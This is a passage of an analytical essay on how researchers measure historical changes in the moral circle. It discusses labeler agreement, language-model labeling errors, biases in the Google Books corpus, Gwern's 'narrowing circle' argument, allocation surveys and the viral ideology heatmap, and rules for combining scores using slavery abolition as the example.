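Here *p*ₒ is the share of passages on which two labelers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two linguistically trained labelers scored 0.71 on whether passages in the Moralization Corpus moralize, which is good for such a subjective question. On a related measure, Mendelsohn and Budak scored 0.67 when they labeled metaphors, while the members of the public they recruited scored only 0.32.

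Labelers may find it easier to agree on roles, at least in news. *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* (2025) reports agreement of 0.93 on who the victim of an article was, which is the role that matters most for moral concern, and about 0.85 on the hero and the villain. An expert had first sorted the labelers' answers into broad groups, which removes many small disagreements.

Labelers' training affects which passages they call moralizing. When five people judged the same 150 passages from the Moralization Corpus, student assistants called 23% to 24% of them moralizing and the experts averaged 38%. The experts had learned a broader definition, so neither group is simply wrong. But a change of labelers halfway through a historical study could look like a change in morality. Defining terms would help, but Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, found that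 61 of 92 papers on morality in language technology didn't define their moral terms.

### Language models as labelers

Millions of books are too many to label by hand, so role labeling on that scale depends on language models. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, tested three of them on over 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news extracts that nearly 700 people had labeled for moral foundations. They used a statistical model to estimate each text's true label from all the labelers' answers. Measured against those estimates, the language models missed 19.4% of the moral content on average, compared with 52.7% for people. The models had a higher false-positive rate, at 16.1% compared with 10.1% for people.

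The models did well, but these labels concern values and don't identify beings. In one comment, the writer scolds a cat's owner for going a week without reporting the cat's theft. No human labeler marked anything moral in it, but Claude Sonnet 4 marked care, among other foundations, and cited concern for the cat's welfare. The comment could equally be about stolen property, and the label "care" alone doesn't show whether the cat is in the writer's moral circle.

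False alarms matter more for a historical score than they do for a single passage. If a share *s* of passages really express care, and the labeler has a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, the measured share is

$$m=s(1-\beta)+(1-s)\,\alpha$$

As with word counts, the errors do little harm if α and β stay the same from decade to decade. But they vary even between modern sources. Claude Sonnet 4 had a false-alarm rate for care of 15.2% on Reddit and 35.8% on Twitter. If 10% of the texts on each site actually expressed care, the formula gives a measured share of about 23% on Reddit and 41% on Twitter. Differences in error rates could create a similarly large false change between 1850 and 1950.

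Specialized programs trained on labeled examples have the same trouble with unfamiliar text. *Less Is Moral* (2026) reports that its detector of moral foundations had an F1 score of 0.72 on Reddit comments, where a score of 1 means finding every real case with no false alarms. When the researchers removed the Reddit examples from its training, the score dropped to 0.38. A detector for old books would have much the same problem, because there are far fewer labeled Victorian sermons than labeled tweets and comments.

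In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), several language models scored texts on the moral foundations. Care, the foundation closest to moral concern, was the only one on which they reached acceptable agreement. A small check found that people struggled with the same foundations as the models.

Models have had more trouble with roles. Becker and colleagues gave five models the same labeling scheme as their human labelers. The best model reached an F1 of about 0.78 on whether a passage moralizes, but F1 was only 0.20 to 0.28 for finding the protagonists and their roles, and at most 0.20 for finding the moral values. The low scores are partly due to strict marking. A model that selected "the poor children" where the labeler had selected "children" got no credit, though giving half credit raised the role scores by only 0.03 to 0.05. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and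 include small, cheap ones, so current models would probably do better.

The five models also labeled 59% of the 150 passages moralizing, far more than the experts did. They often mislabeled neutral text because it contained words such as "duty" and "responsibility", a milder form of the dictionary's mistake. Taking a majority vote of several models doesn't necessarily help. *Conflict or Strategy?* (2026) uses the majority vote of three models to label French politicians as aggressors or targets, which removes errors that only one model makes. But the five models in the German study shared some errors, and their majority vote did slightly worse than the best single model.

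A label can also be correct for the wrong reason. Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared people and models on 500 moral judgments. The models often matched the majority's verdict but differed from people in how often they cited grounds such as harm, respect, justice and promise-keeping. These grounds are crucial for a moral circle score because they show whether a writer wants to protect a horse for the horse's sake or the owner's.

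A model's own moral views could also affect its labels, but the evidence is fairly encouraging. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick recognized speciesist statements 89% of the time but condemned them only 43% of the time, so it could evidently identify a view without objecting to it.

Pairs like the two sentences about drovers would directly test whether a model responds to the demand or to the vocabulary. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) already uses a similar test with fifty questions about animal welfare. Each question has two answers that share most of their vocabulary, but only one supports the animals. A labeler for old books should have to pass a version of this test written in the prose of each period.

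Historians could then label a sample of passages from every decade by hand, estimate α and β for each, and solve the formula for the true share:

$$s=\frac{m-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

With the Twitter figures, this correction turns the measured 41% back into 10%, but it is sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate, α. Even with a thousand hand-labeled passages without care from each decade, α would be uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way, and the corrected share could be between 5% and 15%. For tracking a rare kind of concern, a labeler with few false alarms would need less hand-checking than one with many, even if it missed half of the real cases.

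## Why text measures disagree about the same two centuries

The concern score that Leach and colleagues computed rises over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, while the score that Jetter computed from word counts falls. In *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text*, Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler (2024) found that the traits English-language books associate with 58 stigmatized groups were, on average, about as unpleasant in 2000 as in 1900. All three results come mainly from Google Books, so someone could cite largely the same books as evidence that the moral circle grew, shrank or stayed the same size.

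The two studies conflict less when their scores are compared over the same dates. In American and British English, Jetter's score turned back up in the second half of the twentieth century, when the concern score was also rising, so the studies disagree mainly about the century or so before that. Leach and colleagues also tested whether a curve fitted their scores better than a straight line. The improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057), but much of the rise in concern may still have come late, which would shrink the disagreement further.

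### A library with one copy of each book

Google's books are not a random sample of what people wrote, let alone of what they read. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, compare the collection to a library that holds one copy of each book. Apart from reprints, *Uncle Tom's Cabin* counts for no more than a novel of the same length that sold poorly. But prolific authors can have a large effect on word frequencies. Upton Sinclair published eleven novels about a character named Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953, and in Google's fiction "Lanny" was more common than "Hitler" for most of the Second World War. This weighting applies to all three scores, so it can't explain why they differ.

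The mix of books also changed. To find out how, Pechenick and colleagues compared decades using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If *P* and *Q* are the word frequencies of two decades, *M* is their average, and *H* is Shannon entropy (a measure of how hard it is to guess a randomly drawn word), then

$$D(P,Q)=H(M)-\tfrac12\big(H(P)+H(Q)\big)$$

Pechenick and colleagues measured how much word use differed between decades, on a scale from 0 for identical decades to 1 for decades with no words in common. They could also calculate how much each word contributed to the difference. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the opening and closing parentheses contributed the most. "Data", "model", "percent" and the capitalized "Figure" also became much more common. These words are typical of scientific papers, and their spread can be mistaken for a change in culture. An earlier study found that mentions of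 any given year were falling away more quickly than they once did, and concluded that society was forgetting the past faster. Pechenick and colleagues think the pattern probably reflects how scientists cite older papers.

A growing share of scientific books can lower the frequency of moral words in a corpus even if authors in every field write as they did before. Suppose universalist words make up 0.40% of general books and 0.10% of scientific ones, and science grows from 5% to 25% of all text. The overall share of universalist words then falls from 0.385% to 0.325%, about as much as it fell in American books. Embeddings are less vulnerable to this, because a chemistry textbook that never mentions sisters or foreigners barely changes the vectors for those words.

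Changes in genre could explain a good part of the decline in word counts across all books, but very little of the disagreement between the two studies, because Jetter's score also fell and the concern score also rose within fiction. Pechenick and colleagues found that the 2009 edition of Google's fiction corpus contained a lot of medical literature, and they recommend the 2012 edition instead. But Leach and colleagues apparently used the 2012 edition, judging by the corpus size they report, and Jetter used the 2019 edition.

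Changes of style within fiction may matter more. In the 2012 edition, quotation marks became much more common between the 1930s and the 1940s. By the 1980s, contractions and question marks had also become more common, while "shall" and "must" had become rarer. Fiction apparently now has more dialogue and less lecturing by narrators. Dialogue probably contains few words like "justice" and "impartial", which would lower Jetter's count, but many words like "help", which could move "mother" and "stranger" closer to the words of concern. A single change in style might therefore push the two measures in opposite directions. This is a conjecture, and it would also need to hold for the nineteenth century, where the scores disagree most. A researcher could check it by scoring dialogue and narration separately.

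The range of people who could publish also changed. If women and members of minorities wrote a growing share of books, concern for people like them could rise in print without any established author becoming more sympathetic. That would still be a change in what a society publishes, but it wouldn't show that anyone had changed their mind. Google's public files leave out information about authors for copyright reasons, so researchers can't use them to tell whether the authors changed or their attitudes did. New authors could help explain the rise in the concern score, though there is no obvious reason they would make value words rarer.

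Scanning errors mainly affect Jetter's starting point. Printers around 1800 still used a long *s* that software often reads as an *f*, which turns "same" into "fame". Such errors would hide some uses of "suffer" and "justice", but also of "class" and "respect", so they could raise or lower the score. The concern score starts in the 1830s, so it largely avoids the problem.

### Three different quantities

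Jetter measured how often authors use value words. Leach and colleagues measured how close the names of beings are to words of concern. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler measured how pleasant the traits associated with a group in books are. Jetter's and Leach's studies have the most similar aims, but only four of Leach's eighteen concern words ("care", "caring", "compassion" and "sympathy") appear on Jetter's universalist list, which also includes "war", "justice" and "equal*".

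All three results could be true of the same books. Suppose a researcher takes a million words from each of two decades and finds the following. The numbers are invented, and the example uses words that appear near "foreigner" in place of cosine similarity.

| Count per million words | 1850s | 1950s |
|---|---|---|
| Universalist value words | 4,000 | 3,300 |
| Uses of "foreigner" | 100 | 100 |
| "Foreigner" near a word of concern | 5 | 12 |
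| "Foreigner" near a word of indifference | 8 | 6 |
| "Foreigner" near a pleasant trait | 20 | 20 |
| "Foreigner" near an unpleasant trait | 40 | 40 |

The share of value words falls from 0.40% to 0.33% because authors have dropped hundreds of mentions of war and justice that had nothing to do with foreigners. Concern minus indifference rises from −3 to +6 because authors write about foreigners with more concern. Pleasant minus unpleasant traits stays at −20 because they write about foreigners with no more admiration than before.

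People often pity those they look down on, so concern can grow without admiration. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler take the ten traits closest to each group, from a list of 414, and average how pleasant those traits are. For homeless people in 1900, the closest traits included "helpless" and "lonely". Both words are unpleasant, but an author who calls homeless people helpless and lonely may well be asking readers to care about them.

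This difference in what the studies measure is probably the largest cause of the conflict, because it could produce all three trends even with a perfect corpus and perfect instruments. But it doesn't explain all of the conflict. Leach and colleagues also measured plain positivity, using words such as "love" and "murder", and found that it rose for their 84 beings. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler measured something similar, with similar tools and mostly the same books, but found a flat trend. The remaining differences are the period, the exact words and the beings. The beings seem the most likely cause, since Leach and colleagues' list includes husbands, dogs and forests, while Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler's includes gangs and people who are blind, mute or homeless.

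### Changing words and unstable vectors

Word frequency can distort cosine similarities, and group labels can change meaning or have several meanings. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler controlled for all three problems in the groups for which they had data, and the trend stayed flat. It also stayed flat when they represented a sample of the groups by only their four most central and frequent labels, and when they switched to the much smaller Corpus of Historical American English. They also rated each trait by how pleasant the word was at the time, so a word that changed from a compliment to an insult would count as positive in the earlier period and negative in the later one. Leach and colleagues controlled for how often each being was mentioned but not for changes in meaning or multiple meanings, so their rising trend is less secure than the flat one.

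The two scores also handle new vocabulary differently. Leach and colleagues kept only words that had vectors in every decade. "Uncaring" was one of their original words for indifference but is missing from the final list, presumably because early authors used it too rarely. This rule also keeps newly coined words out of the concern score. Jetter's count has no such rule, so words that entered English after 1800, such as "communism", could lower the universalism score without affecting the concern score.

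Other words stayed in use, but their meanings broadened. The psychologist Nick Haslam calls this "concept creep" when it happens to concepts of harm. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* explains that these concepts spread to new settings, as bullying did from the schoolyard to the workplace, and to milder cases, as when people describe increasingly subtle acts as prejudice. Two of Haslam's examples, abuse and prejudice, are on Jetter's universalist list, so part of the late upturn in universalist language may come from authors applying old words to more things.

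People on the political left tend to see this widening of concepts as growing care for others, while people on the right tend to see it as oversensitivity. Either way, most of the people the wider concepts protect, such as office workers, were already inside the moral circle.

Vectors also vary by chance, because training starts from random numbers and a rare word may appear in only a few unusual books. Leach and colleagues used one ready-made model per decade, so they could not tell how much their scores would change if the models were retrained. Random errors are unlikely to produce a steady trend over seventeen decades, but the amount of error could also change steadily, since the number of words in Google Books grew exponentially between 1800 and 2000.

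Noise tends to pull cosines toward zero, so as noise shrank, beings with positive scores should have moved up and beings with negative scores down. Leach and colleagues found no sign that high scorers gained more than low scorers, which counts somewhat against noise as the main cause, although their estimate was imprecise. Each of these faults is probably small, but the rise in the concern score is also small, so a few faults in the same direction could produce much of it.

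### Beings that nobody thinks to list

Researchers choose which beings to track from a present-day standpoint. Leach and colleagues took words from a modern questionnaire where they could, and their 84 words include grandfathers but no dead ancestors, gods, saints, ghosts or fetuses.

A list of the beings people care about at the end of a period can make a moral circle of constant size appear to have grown. Suppose that in 1800 people cared about 100 kinds of beings, and that by 2000 they had dropped 30 of these and added 30 others. A researcher who lists the 100 kinds people care about in 2000 will find that only 70 of them were inside the circle in 1800 and report growth of 43%. A researcher who used a list from 1800 would report that the circle had shrunk by 30%.

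The real list is less biased than this, because it also includes beings that few people care much about now, such as snakes and invaders. The bias could still have raised the concern score somewhat. It can't have affected Jetter's trend in the same way, because Jetter's score doesn't track beings.

In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern argues that the idea of an expanding circle suffers from this bias. People call it progress when they begin to care about a being, but once they stop, they no longer see it as a candidate for concern and so don't count the loss. A commenter in the online discussion *the ever expanding moral circle* adds that people never feel the circle narrowing, because whatever has left it no longer seems to matter.

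The gods are Gwern's main example. In Herodotus, a messenger meets the god Pan on the road, and Pan complains that the messenger's city has neglected him. The city takes the complaint seriously and makes amends. Animals that people once held sacred, such as snakes, have lost the protection that their sacred status gave them.

The dead have also lost standing. When William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, he provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, mainly to pray for his soul. By the time Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college, described the arrangement in *The God Delusion*, the prayers had dwindled to two a year.

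Other examples look more like cycles. Early Roman law required fathers to kill deformed newborns, and the empire later banned infanticide, apparently with little effect. Attitudes to abortion have also shifted back and forth. Judicial torture disappeared and returned several times in Europe and China, and Gwern doubts that modern prisons are much better, citing an official estimate that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in American detention in 2008. He thinks the evidence is too weak to say whether concern for future generations has grown or shrunk. He ends by asking whether "shifting circle" would be a better name.

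People who stopped honoring Pan may have stopped believing in him, so their morals need not have changed. Gwern anticipates this objection with C. S. Lewis's argument that people deserve no moral credit for not executing witches if they don't believe witches exist.

The reply is sound, but it also rules out some evidence for an expanding circle. If losses that come from new factual beliefs don't count, neither do gains that come from them, such as greater concern for fish among people who have learned that fish may feel pain. Gwern also points out that many people who still believe in supernatural beings no longer defer to them. In Iceland, builders may delay a project because of elves, but then they go ahead.

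Someone who shares Singer's view might instead reply that gods and the dead feel nothing, so leaving them out corrects a mistake. This argument works well for the gods, though some people would say a promise to a dead man still binds. It doesn't work for prisoners or newborns, who plainly can suffer. However, prisoners are a weak example of a narrowing circle, because earlier societies also treated them terribly.

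Gwern's examples are a bigger problem for measuring the moral circle than for Singer's philosophy. Singer can say that some beings never belonged in the circle, but a researcher who claims to measure its size has to count the beings that people have dropped from it as well as those they have added.

Gwern also suspects that some apparent moral advances result from easier circumstances. The United States hasn't executed anyone for treason in decades, but it is also so secure that hardly any traitor could do it serious harm. If he is right, a text score could rise because life became safer and fall again in a crisis.

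### A test that could settle it

A fair comparison would apply all three measures to the same books, decades and beings. The Corpus of Historical American English is a good choice because it has a balanced mix of genres and researchers can use whole passages. The 2012 edition of Google's fiction corpus could serve as a check. Half of the beings should come from a list based on modern questionnaires, and half from sermons, prayer books and legal treatises of the 1830s. The older sources would add God, saints, the dead and probably others that a modern researcher wouldn't think of.

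The words of concern would also need to change. People who honored God or their ancestors felt reverence and obedience, not sympathy, so the present list would miss most of their devotion. Jetter's list does include "revere*" and "venerate*", but as communal words, so piety lowers the universalism score. The test should score reverence separately.

Different causes of the conflict would then lead to different results:

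| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Value words become rarer overall but more common near the names of beings | The studies measured different things, and both trends are real |
| Concern rises for the modern list and falls for the list from the 1830s | The circle shifted, and the choice of beings made it look as if it grew |
| Concern rises just as much for words like "rubble" | The rise comes from general changes in English |
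| Concern rises for stigmatized groups whose traits stay equally unpleasant | Authors came to pity these groups more without respecting them more |
| The scores for all beings change a lot when researchers retrain the models | The vectors are too unstable to support a small trend |

Even a clear result would need supporting evidence from outside the books. Durrheim and colleagues describe a study that offers a model. Researchers measured how strongly embeddings associated occupations with women, and the scores correlated at 0.50 with the share of women in each occupation. Over the twentieth century, occupations became less associated with men as women entered them. Moral concern has no equally good outside measure, and Leach and colleagues concede that embeddings don't match surveyed beliefs closely over time.

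Donations to distant famines, petition signatures and the language of private letters could each provide a partial check. The frequency of a topic would be a poor check because it seems to reflect how fiercely people argue about a group more than how much they care about it. For example, words associated with slavery became more common before the American Civil War and again before the civil rights movement.

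Researchers would also have to decide in advance how much delay to allow between a reform and its effect on the scores. According to earlier work that Pechenick and colleagues cite, events take roughly a decade to affect the emotional content of books. If researchers picked the delay after seeing the scores, they could match almost any bump to some reform.

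## Whether more concern for one group means less for another

Adding up a society's concern for many beings makes most sense if concern for one doesn't reduce concern for another. Many people suspect that someone who worries about foreigners or fish has less concern left for their family. If so, concern for family could fall unnoticed while the score for outsiders rises.

More concern for one group could plausibly mean less for another if concern involves giving attention, time or money, which are limited. Moral standing isn't limited in this way. If a court begins to hear complaints from foreigners, citizens may wait longer for a judge, but they are still just as entitled to a hearing.

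Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* that during the COVID-19 pandemic, attention to climate change fell as attention to the virus rose, but worry about climate change did not fall. In Britain, the share of tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%, while a survey of the same 1,858 residents before and during the pandemic found little decline in concern. Counting words alone would therefore have overstated the decline in concern.

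Text scores can also create a trade-off through arithmetic if they measure each group's share of the total. Suppose one decade's books use "care" 60 times near "sister" and 40 times near "foreigner", and a later decade's books use it 90 times near each. The count for "sister" has risen by half, but its share has fallen from 60% to 50%. Leach and colleagues' concern score isn't a share of this kind, so it could rise for all 84 beings at once.

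Questionnaires can fail to separate moral standing from claims on resources. Crimston and colleagues describe moral concern as ranging from basic moral rights to binding obligations that override others. A person can respect the basic rights of any number of beings but can't give all of them priority.

### Dividing a hundred points

Fixed-budget questions make respondents trade concern for one group against concern for another. Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, gave 131 Americans 100 "moral units" to divide among sixteen categories, from immediate family to all things in existence. The first nine categories were human and the last seven non-human. The instructions said that the categories didn't overlap, so units given to "all mammals" didn't also count toward one's cousins.

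The more conservative people were, the more of their points they gave to humans (a correlation of 0.32), while liberals divided theirs more evenly between humans and nonhumans. Because the total was fixed, the correlation with points for nonhumans had to be −0.32, so it isn't a separate finding. The pattern was similar when people said how one should ideally divide the points (0.26).

An even split doesn't mean that people care equally about individuals. Suppose someone gives 10 points to an immediate family of five and 20 points to the more than seven billion people on other continents. Each relative gets 2 points, at least 700 million times as much as each stranger.

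The researchers also computed the size of each person's circle by multiplying the points in each category by the category's rank, from 1 to 16, and adding the results. Someone who divides the points equally among all sixteen categories scores 850. Someone who gives everything to the fifteenth category, which adds inert things such as rocks, scores 1,500 despite leaving out every human being. The score therefore measures how far out a person's concern is centered rather than how much it includes.

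Waytz and colleagues acknowledged that the budget was artificial, so they let another 263 people hand out as many units as they liked. Conservatives still gave a larger proportion to humans, but the correlation was only 0.14. Political views didn't predict the total number of units people gave, and the researchers concluded that liberals and conservatives have the same amount of moral regard but distribute it differently.

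The totals can't support that conclusion. They ranged from 10 to 10⁵³, so a few enormous answers could determine a correlation almost entirely. That is probably why the correlations for humans, for nonhumans and for everything combined were all 0.04. Dropping the most extreme respondent made no difference, but the next largest answers could then have had the same effect. The proportions are more trustworthy because they can't exceed 1.

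### The heatmap

The best-known result of this research is a pair of heatmaps of liberals' and conservatives' moral concern. The conservatives' map is brightest near the center, which represents family, while the liberals' map is brightest in the outer rings. According to Big Think's *The story behind the internet's most viral (and misunderstood) political meme*, people used the maps in early 2025 to defend the shutdown of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. Dolan (2026) reports in *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* that right-wing commentators and the US Department of Homeland Security used them to claim that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own families.

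The maps show where the same 131 people who divided the points placed the outer limit of their moral circle, which they marked by clicking on a ring. Under the instructions, each ring included all the smaller ones, so anyone who clicked on "all mammals" was also including their family and every other human being. A bright outer ring means that many liberals drew their boundary there, but it doesn't measure how much they cared about anything inside it.

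The mistake is easy to make because the paper's caption describes the maps as "indicating highest moral allocation", which sounds like the points task. The color scales also differ, with a maximum of 20 for liberals and 12 for conservatives.

Law, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested the popular reading in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*. They analyzed a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans, four online samples totaling 3,201 people, and a new sample of 899. When people could give each being any rating from 0 to 3, those who cared more about distant beings didn't care less about close ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Dispelling the Myth of Moral Inversion*, reports a positive correlation between the two kinds of concern.

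Free ratings are a lenient test, though. Most people rate their family at or near the maximum, so a modest decline in concern for family might not show. Some people give high ratings to everything, which produces a positive correlation whether or not they would make sacrifices for anyone.

People in the new sample therefore also divided 100 points. Liberals gave more than conservatives to plants and future generations, and slightly less to family and friends. But people of every political leaning gave the most to those closest to them, which is good evidence against the claim that liberals reverse the usual order. According to Dolan, political views often explained only 1% to 3% of the differences in concern for distant beings.

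A fixed budget also leaves open whose share shrinks when concern for one group grows. Waytz and colleagues' sixteen categories don't include the respondent, so a gain for strangers had to come from another category. *Group Identity, Moral Expansiveness, and Generosity Across 69 Countries* analyzed an allocation task in which 51,404 adults could also keep a share for themselves. People with wider moral circles kept less and gave more to both national and international charities, so on average their extra giving to foreigners came from their own share rather than their compatriots'.

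### Pulls toward the near and the far

People can want to put their family first and also feel that everyone should count equally. *Centripetal and centrifugal forces in the moral circle* (Graham, Waytz and colleagues, 2017) describes these as two opposing forces within each person. A centripetal force pulls concern inward through attachment, loyalty and a sense of duty to close others, while a centrifugal force pushes it outward through compassion, fairness and a reluctance to limit who counts. Both appear early in life. In research the paper reviews, three-year-olds gave more to siblings and friends than to strangers, but they also told a doll to share toys equally.

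Graham and colleagues leave open whether concern for one group can grow only at the expense of concern for another. In some experiments, prompting people to think about caring for their own group made them more biased against outsiders, at least when the outsiders seemed threatening. Some psychologists, however, argue that empathy depends on motivation rather than on a limited supply. Edmund Burke thought that love of one's "little platoon" was the first step toward love of mankind. These views are compatible if attachment to one's own group helps people care about strangers when they feel safe but turns them against strangers when they feel threatened.

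Later work suggests that loyalty doesn't always narrow people's concern. Among the kidney donors, effective altruists and ordinary adults whom Law and colleagues studied, people who put more weight on family loyalty were less inclined to help impartially, but those who put more weight on loyalty to their group were more inclined to. The donors scored higher than the ordinary adults on group loyalty, though lower on another questionnaire's measure of loyalty. A person's "group" may be a village or all of humanity, so the word alone doesn't show whether loyalty narrows or widens concern.

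Concern for distant others does not necessarily grow with age. *When development constricts our moral circle* reviews evidence that younger children are often more likely than older children and adults to think that distant others deserve help or protection. If this is right, children may partly learn whom to exclude from moral concern as they grow up.

### People who don't exist yet

Longtermism is the view that the welfare of far-future generations matters greatly and that people today can affect it. Critics say its supporters neglect people who are alive now. Psychologists tested this in 2024 by reanalyzing earlier data and running five new studies, with 4,032 participants in total. They classed anyone who scored at least 75 out of 100 on a questionnaire about longtermist beliefs as a longtermist.

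In the first new study, longtermists expressed more concern than other participants for present-day outgroups and for nature, by about a third of a standard deviation each. A later study found no clear difference in concern for present beings, but a larger replication with 1,166 people found one. Even longtermists expressed less concern for future people than for present-day outgroups or nature.

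These results count against the claim that longtermists feel less for the living. They don't show what longtermists would do with a limited budget, because neither questionnaire included a trade-off between present and future welfare. Governments face that trade-off when, for example, they decide how much to spend now on preventing disasters in later centuries.

### Whether hostility moves from group to group

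Total hostility might also be limited, or at least constant, so that people become more hostile to one group as they accept another. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler suggest this as a partial explanation for why books from 1900 and 2000 associated the 58 stigmatized groups they studied with about equally unpleasant traits, on average. They call this shift of negativity from one group to another "replacement". Their historical example is the Great Migration of Black Americans to northern states between 1915 and 1930, when hostility toward Black people there grew as hostility toward European immigrants declined.

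The average trend in their data was −0.0030 (95% credible interval −0.0042 to −0.0017). They treat this slight drift toward more negative traits as practically zero. If this is the change per decade, as seems likely, it adds up to −0.03 over the century. Homeless people's score in 1900 was −0.10, so the drift is small but perhaps not negligible.

Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler found no meaningful change for 33 of the groups. They classed the other 25 as possible cases of replacement only because their scores had changed. But all 25 scores became more negative. If negativity had moved from one group to another, at least one group's score should have become less negative, and none on the list clearly did.

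The individual trends don't cancel out either. Seventeen groups have estimates above zero, though each could easily be due to chance. Together, these gains offset only about a tenth of the other groups' declines. The average is nearly flat because most groups barely changed and the rest became somewhat more negative.

Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler also looked for transfers of negativity between groups with similar stereotypes. Only one group, asexual people, fitted the pattern, and the groups that supposedly benefited, such as infertile people and atheists, had no clear trend. For 19 others, the researchers suggest that negativity moved in some way unrelated to similar stereotypes, but failing to find where it came from is weak evidence that it moved at all. The remaining five changed in the same direction as similar groups, whereas displacement would move them in opposite directions.

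Some of the declines probably reflect changes in vocabulary. The steepest is for people with HIV, a virus that scientists identified only in the 1980s. In 1900 the traits closest to this group's labels included "helpful" and "efficient", perhaps because "aids" then meant "helps". "Gay" was close to "jolly" that year. The researchers' checks for changes in meaning support the nearly flat average, but they don't show that individual trends like these are reliable.

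Transfer is still possible, since hostility could have come from groups that weren't on the list. A better test, similar to the migration example, would compare newspapers from cities where many Black migrants arrived with those from similar cities where few did, to see whether the portrayal of European immigrants improved more in the cities with many arrivals.

### Four ways to judge the same scores

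When some beings gain and others lose, a researcher needs a rule for combining the scores. Let *s*ᵢ be the score of party *i* before a change and *s*ᵢ′ its score afterward, and let τ be a threshold for counting as inside the moral circle. Three simple summaries are the sum, the number of parties at or above the threshold, and the lowest score:

$$S=\sum_i s_i\qquad\quad N=\#\{i:s_i\ge\tau\}\qquad\quad L=\min_i s_i$$

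A no-loss rule compares the parties one at a time and accepts a change only if

$$s_i'\ge s_i\quad\text{for every } i$$

Economists use a similar test, the Pareto criterion, for people's welfare. The table applies all four rules to an invented society with slavery and two possible futures for it. Free people become more affectionate toward each other and their horses in one future, and abolish slavery in the other. Scores run from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 5.

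| | Before | More affection | Abolition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slaveholders | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Free workers | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Foreigners | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Horses | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Slaves, later freed | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| **Sum** | 24 | 29 | 26 |
| **Number at 5 or above** | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Lowest score** | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Does anyone lose?** | | No | Yes, slaveholders |

More affection produces a higher sum than abolition, although it leaves the slaves' score unchanged. Abolition does better on both the number of scores above the threshold and the lowest score. The no-loss rule allows more affection but rules out abolition, because abolition lowers the slaveholders' score from 9 to 6.

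Each of the first three rules can also give misleading results. The sum treats each kind of being as one unit, however many individuals it contains. If slaves outnumbered slaveholders ten to one, weighting by population would turn abolition's net gain of 2 points into a gain of 47. The count depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 7, abolition reduces the number of parties inside the circle from one to none. The lowest score reflects only the party at the bottom. On the Moral Expansiveness Scale that is usually the villains, so this rule would mostly track attitudes to criminals.

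Worse, the no-loss rule lets anyone who benefits from an injustice veto reform. It would have blocked women's suffrage too, if men's lost monopoly on voting counted as a loss. The rule is attractive because it prevents a majority from improving the total by sacrificing a minority. It has to distinguish between kinds of loss to keep that protection without also protecting slavery.

### Losing a privilege and losing standing

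Abolition takes a privilege from slaveholders, the power to own and command other people, but they keep their moral standing. A former slaveholder can still go to court, it is still wrong to beat him or burn down his house, and his suffering matters as much as it did before.

One way to tell moral standing from privilege is to ask whether everyone could have it at once. Everyone can have moral standing, but nobody can own slaves unless someone else is a slave, so that privilege depends on other people having less standing or none. Similarly, when foreigners' interests come to count equally, citizens lose their higher rank, but their interests still count.

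The no-loss rule could therefore require only that no party loses its standing. In the table, nobody who starts at 5 or above could fall below 5. Abolition passes this revised rule because slaveholders end at 6. A version in which foreigners also fell from 5 to 4 would fail, even though the sum would still rise by a point. The rule also needs to protect parties that start below 5, such as the horses, whose scores could otherwise fall to zero without breaking it.

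A lost privilege can still be a real loss. When the British Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million to compensate the owners and nothing for the slaves. Owners who faced ruin had an interest in avoiding it, and a careful account of the change should record that interest, even though it can't justify keeping other people as property.

A text score can't make this distinction by itself. The score for "slaveholder" could fall because writers stop deferring to slaveholders or because they start calling for slaveholders to be killed. Only the second would mean that slaveholders were losing their standing, and a researcher would have to read the passages to tell which had happened. Even after reading them, it can be hard to say which kind of loss is involved, as when concern for a fetus limits a pregnant woman's control over her body or concern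 for animals deprives a farmer of his livelihood.

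## Fetuses and pregnant women

Opponents of abortion say they are widening the moral circle to include the unborn, while supporters of abortion rights say they are defending an earlier widening, which gave women full standing. A researcher who measured moral progress by counting the kinds of beings inside the circle would report the inclusion of fetuses as progress, but only people who already opposed abortion would believe that result.

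Words of care don't distinguish the two sides of the abortion debate either. According to Koralewska and Zielińska's *‘Defending the unborn’, ‘protecting women’ and ‘preserving culture and nation’*, writers in the Polish right-wing press present the fight against abortion as a defense of both women and the unborn. Kaur and Sasahara's *Quantifying moral foundations from various topics on Twitter conversations* (2016) found "abortion" among the words closest to care, the moral foundation concerned with harm. Tweets about killing babies and tweets about women dying after illegal abortions would both contribute to that result.

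Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues argue in *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions* that American liberals and conservatives both judge acts by the harm they see in them, but disagree about who is most vulnerable. In their eight studies, assumptions about vulnerability helped explain disagreement about abortion. This evidence is indirect because the assumptions concerned four broad themes (the environment, "the othered", the powerful and the divine) rather than fetuses and pregnant women.

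### Including the unborn

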